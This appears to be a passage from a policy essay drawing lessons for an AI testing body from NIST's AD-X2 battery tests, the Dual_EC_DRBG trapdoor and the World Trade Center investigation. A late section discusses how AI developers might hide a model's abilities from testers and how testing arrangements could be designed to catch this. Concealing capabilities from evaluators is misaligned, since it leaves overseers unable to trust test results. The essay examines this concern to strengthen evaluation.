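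The Academy's reviewers reported on 30 October. They judged the Bureau's battery testing "excellent", agreed that AD-X2 was without merit, and advised the Bureau to stop testing it. Weeks had reinstated Astin as director more than two months earlier, so the scientists' protests probably did more than the review to save his job, though the review did more for the Bureau's scientific reputation.

Neither helped much with the decisions that the tests were supposed to inform. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order against Ritchie in August 1953. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956, after its hearing examiner had ruled that the customers' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence. The Bureau's most striking result came after regulators had stopped waiting for an answer. In July 1953 it had put an additive into three of six batteries in its own power supply,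 a small sample. Ten and a half years later, the treated batteries had on average 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones.

These tests took up little of the Bureau's budget. In 1952, all its testing for regulators cost about $25,000, or 0.05 percent of its spending. A second committee, which reviewed the whole Bureau, called the decline of its basic research since 1950 "tragic" and found that weapons work had grown too large in comparison. Commerce moved about 2,000 weapons staff to the military. Urgent missile work for the government did seem to crowd out research, but the controversial battery tests had little to do with it.

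### The random-number generator

Encryption relies on keys that nobody can guess, and computers make those keys with a random-number generator. If an attacker can predict the generator's output, even strong encryption is useless. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), a generator the NSA had contributed.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together. It also keeps a secret number, s. To produce output, it adds Q to itself s times to get the point sQ, and releases most of the digits of that point's first coordinate. It then calculates sP, and the first coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate s from sQ.

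But suppose the person who chose the points secretly made P a multiple of Q, so that P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can reconstruct sQ from the output and calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the next secret number, which gives all the later output. Such hidden access is called a trapdoor. Other users would see nothing wrong, because they cannot work out d.

Researchers also found a simpler fault, a slight bias in the output like that of a weighted die. Dropping more digits would have removed the bias and also blocked the trapdoor, because an attacker has to guess the missing digits to reconstruct sQ. The most common version of the generator drops 16 binary digits, which leaves at most 65,536 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try quickly. Dropping 128 would leave more than 10³⁸. The NSA argued that the bias needed no fix, and NIST accepted this.

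*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the outside review of the affair from the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes individual reports by experts in security and cryptography. In one, Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium writes that NIST staff asked in October 2004 where P and Q came from and learned only that the NSA had said not to talk about it. Members of the industry committee working on a parallel standard knew about the possible trapdoor by 2005, and two researchers presented it at a major conference in 2007. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

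NIST kept Dual_EC partly because the Defense Department already used it. The standard let companies generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's, and NIST validated only products that included them. Preneel thought concern for existing users was a weak argument. Two computers can communicate securely even if they generate random numbers differently, so NIST could have allowed other points without disrupting anyone.

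In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and later withdrew it.

The reviewers disagreed about what the NSA had done. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately weakened the algorithm. Preneel called NIST negligent but had not seen enough documents to judge whether it was complicit. They agreed more on how the mistake happened. NIST had relied too much on the NSA, and it had kept such poor records that it struggled to explain its own decisions. Felten added that NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time and that its staff were rushed.

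NIST's staff gave the reviewers a good explanation of their error. The staff had asked whether Dual_EC contained a trapdoor, which only the NSA could answer. They should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one, and they could have answered that using public mathematics.

The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, keep better records and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. About ten months passed between the first news reports and the final recommendations, according to the timetable in Kelsey (2015), a talk by one of NIST's cryptographers. NIST released emails, meeting notes and its memorandum of understanding with the NSA, and NIST (2015) reported back to the committee the following February. NIST also retained some trust because it had chosen an earlier encryption standard, AES, through an open international competition that cryptographers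 still admired.

### The World Trade Center

NIST announced its investigation of the World Trade Center collapses on 21 August 2002, and the president signed the National Construction Safety Team Act on 1 October, according to congressional testimony by William Jeffrey, then NIST's director (NIST). Congress, engineers and the victims' families wanted to know why the buildings had fallen and what should change. An earlier federal study had struggled to get building plans, and workers had already sent much of the steel for scrap. The Act gave investigators the power to demand evidence and required them to publish a report.

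The investigators examined 236 pieces of recovered steel and thousands of photographs and videos, and interviewed about a thousand people. They simulated the aircraft impacts, the fires and the response of the structures, using the results of each simulation in the next. They varied uncertain inputs, such as the speed of the aircraft, and preferred the cases that best matched the photographs and videos. Fitting a model this way is reasonable for an event that nobody can repeat, but it does not establish that the model can predict another collapse.

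NIST finished its reports on the two towers in 2005, after three years. The report on WTC 7, a 47-storey building that no aircraft had hit, took until November 2008. A new building had opened on the same site more than two years earlier, so its architects had to design it without NIST's explanation of why the old one collapsed.

NIST published its draft reports for comment. According to Fire Engineering's *NIST releases Final WTC 7 Report*, the comments on the WTC 7 draft led to clarifications but did not change the main finding, that fire caused the collapse. At least one correction was substantial. After David Chandler, a physics teacher, objected to the draft's account of how fast the building fell, NIST accepted in the final report that the building had been in free fall for a little over two seconds.

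Occupational Health & Safety's *Last Report Completes NIST's Study of 9/11 Fires, Collapses* (2008) noted that sceptics were still arguing that burning jet fuel could not have brought the buildings down. That objection is weak, because steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, and WTC 7 burned without any jet fuel. Some critics had more relevant expertise, including James Quintiere, a former head of NIST's fire science division, who called for an independent review of the investigation.

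The most important criticism for other testers is that NIST refused to release some of the inputs to its WTC 7 model, on the grounds that they could help someone destroy a building. In 2020 engineers at the University of Alaska Fairbanks built their own model and concluded that fire had not caused the collapse. A group that already rejected NIST's explanation paid for their study, which is a reason for caution. But without the withheld inputs, outsiders can't fully trace why the two models gave different results.

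NIST had no power to impose its recommendations, which affected about 37 national standards, according to NIST's *WTC Disaster Study Recommendations*. Jeffrey could only ask the bodies that write and adopt building codes to give the recommendations "immediate and serious consideration" (FacilitiesNet's *NIST Releases Final World Trade Center Investigation Report*). Those bodies adopted some, including an extra stairway in very tall new buildings. This lack of power may have protected the investigators, because a property developer who disliked a recommendation could fight it in a code committee and had less reason to attack them.

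### What differed between the cases

| | AD-X2 | Dual_EC | World Trade Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the method public? | Mostly, until the department halted publication in 1953 | Yes, except for the origin of the two points | Mostly, but NIST withheld some model data |
| Could outsiders repeat the work? | Yes, with batteries and the powder | They could check the mathematics, but not how the NSA chose the points | Only in part |
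| Did the institute depend on another agency's expertise? | No | Yes, on the NSA | No, though it hired outside firms |
| Did it have time? | Years overall, but the 1952 test was rushed | Years, but too few staff hours | Yes, three to six years |
| What helped to repair trust? | Scientists' protests and the Academy's review | An outside review and the release of records | Public drafts, although some critics remain |

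The Bureau could clear up the confusion over MIT's results in eight weeks because anyone could buy the powder and a battery. Open-weight models are also available to anyone, so Japan's testers could run the same GLM-5.3 as CAISI. Tests of unreleased models and tests with secret tasks are closer to the WTC 7 model, for which the institute published its reasoning but withheld some inputs for security reasons.

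An institute that publishes a method should also have to respond to criticism of it. Outsiders found the flaw in Dual_EC years before NIST acted on it. Lipner therefore recommended that NIST record every objection to a draft standard and resolve it before publication. CAISI could easily do the same with the comments on AI 800-2, its draft guide to benchmarks.

### Controls and negative results

The untreated batteries in Astin's test served the same purpose as a baseline in AI testing. Officials apparently had no such comparison when they imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But a government has more justification for acting early on a model that may be dangerous than on a useless battery powder, which does little harm while scientists argue about it.

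Ritchie could always say that a different test would have shown a benefit. AI testers have the same problem whenever they report that a model cannot do something, because somebody may later find a better prompt. The Bureau's chemists knew that the same salts behave the same way in solution, whoever sells them, so they had good reason to expect that further tests would also show no benefit. AI testers are in a worse position because they have no comparable theory for ruling out prompts they haven't tried.

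An AI testing body can at least avoid Astin's problem with the unwritten rule by preregistering its tests. If the tasks have to stay secret, it can publish a dated digital fingerprint of the task file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

### Advice from an interested party

The NSA had a reason to want weak encryption, since part of its job is to read other people's messages. It has no equally obvious reason to misjudge how well an AI model can hack, although it may want to use such models itself. But NIST's position is weaker now than it was with Dual_EC. The law made NIST responsible for the encryption standard and required it only to consult the NSA, so it could have said no. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides, in consultation with NIST, which AI models meet the classified standard for hacking ability.

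AI developers may be a closer match for the NSA's role in Dual_EC. They know more about their models than the testers do, often supply the version and settings for the test, and benefit from a reassuring result. Testers will rarely be able to tell whether a particular company is cheating. They can more usefully ask whether the company could hide an ability under the planned arrangements, and change the arrangements if it could. For example, they could insist on running some tests after release, through the product that the public buys.

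### Time and political pressure

NIST had seven years to reject Dual_EC while the algorithm was in the standard, but the staff responsible had other projects and lacked the right expertise. A later deadline therefore helps an AI testing body only if qualified staff are free to use the extra weeks.

The World Trade Center investigation had both, but it took much longer than a pre-release test could. It is a better template for investigating an AI accident. Investigators would need logs and witnesses, though, and CAISI has no legal power to demand either. They would also have to work faster than NIST did, because a finding about a model no longer in use would help only if newer models shared the fault.

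In March 1953, the National Bureau of Standards was ordered to stop publishing about batteries. The reported pause on CAISI's public reports in June 2026 is similar, and CAISI, like the Bureau then, is part of the Commerce Department. The 1953 order was supposed to last until the department finished studying the matter, but as far as NIST's historian could tell, nobody ever lifted it. The Bureau's *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) was marked restricted, and NIST approved it for public release only in October 2015.

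The motives seem to have been different, though. Sheaffer objected to a particular result, while no public evidence suggests that officials paused CAISI's reports because they disliked a finding. If officials did object to a result, CAISI would have less protection than the Bureau had. Weeks backed down when hundreds of employees, some of them essential to the missile programme, threatened to leave. A similar threat from CAISI's staff would be believable, because most of them could probably find better-paid work quickly, but it might worry the government less because there are only a few dozen of them.

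The Bureau eventually protected itself by no longer testing commercial products. A public AI testing body can't do that, because officials created it to tell them about particular companies' models.
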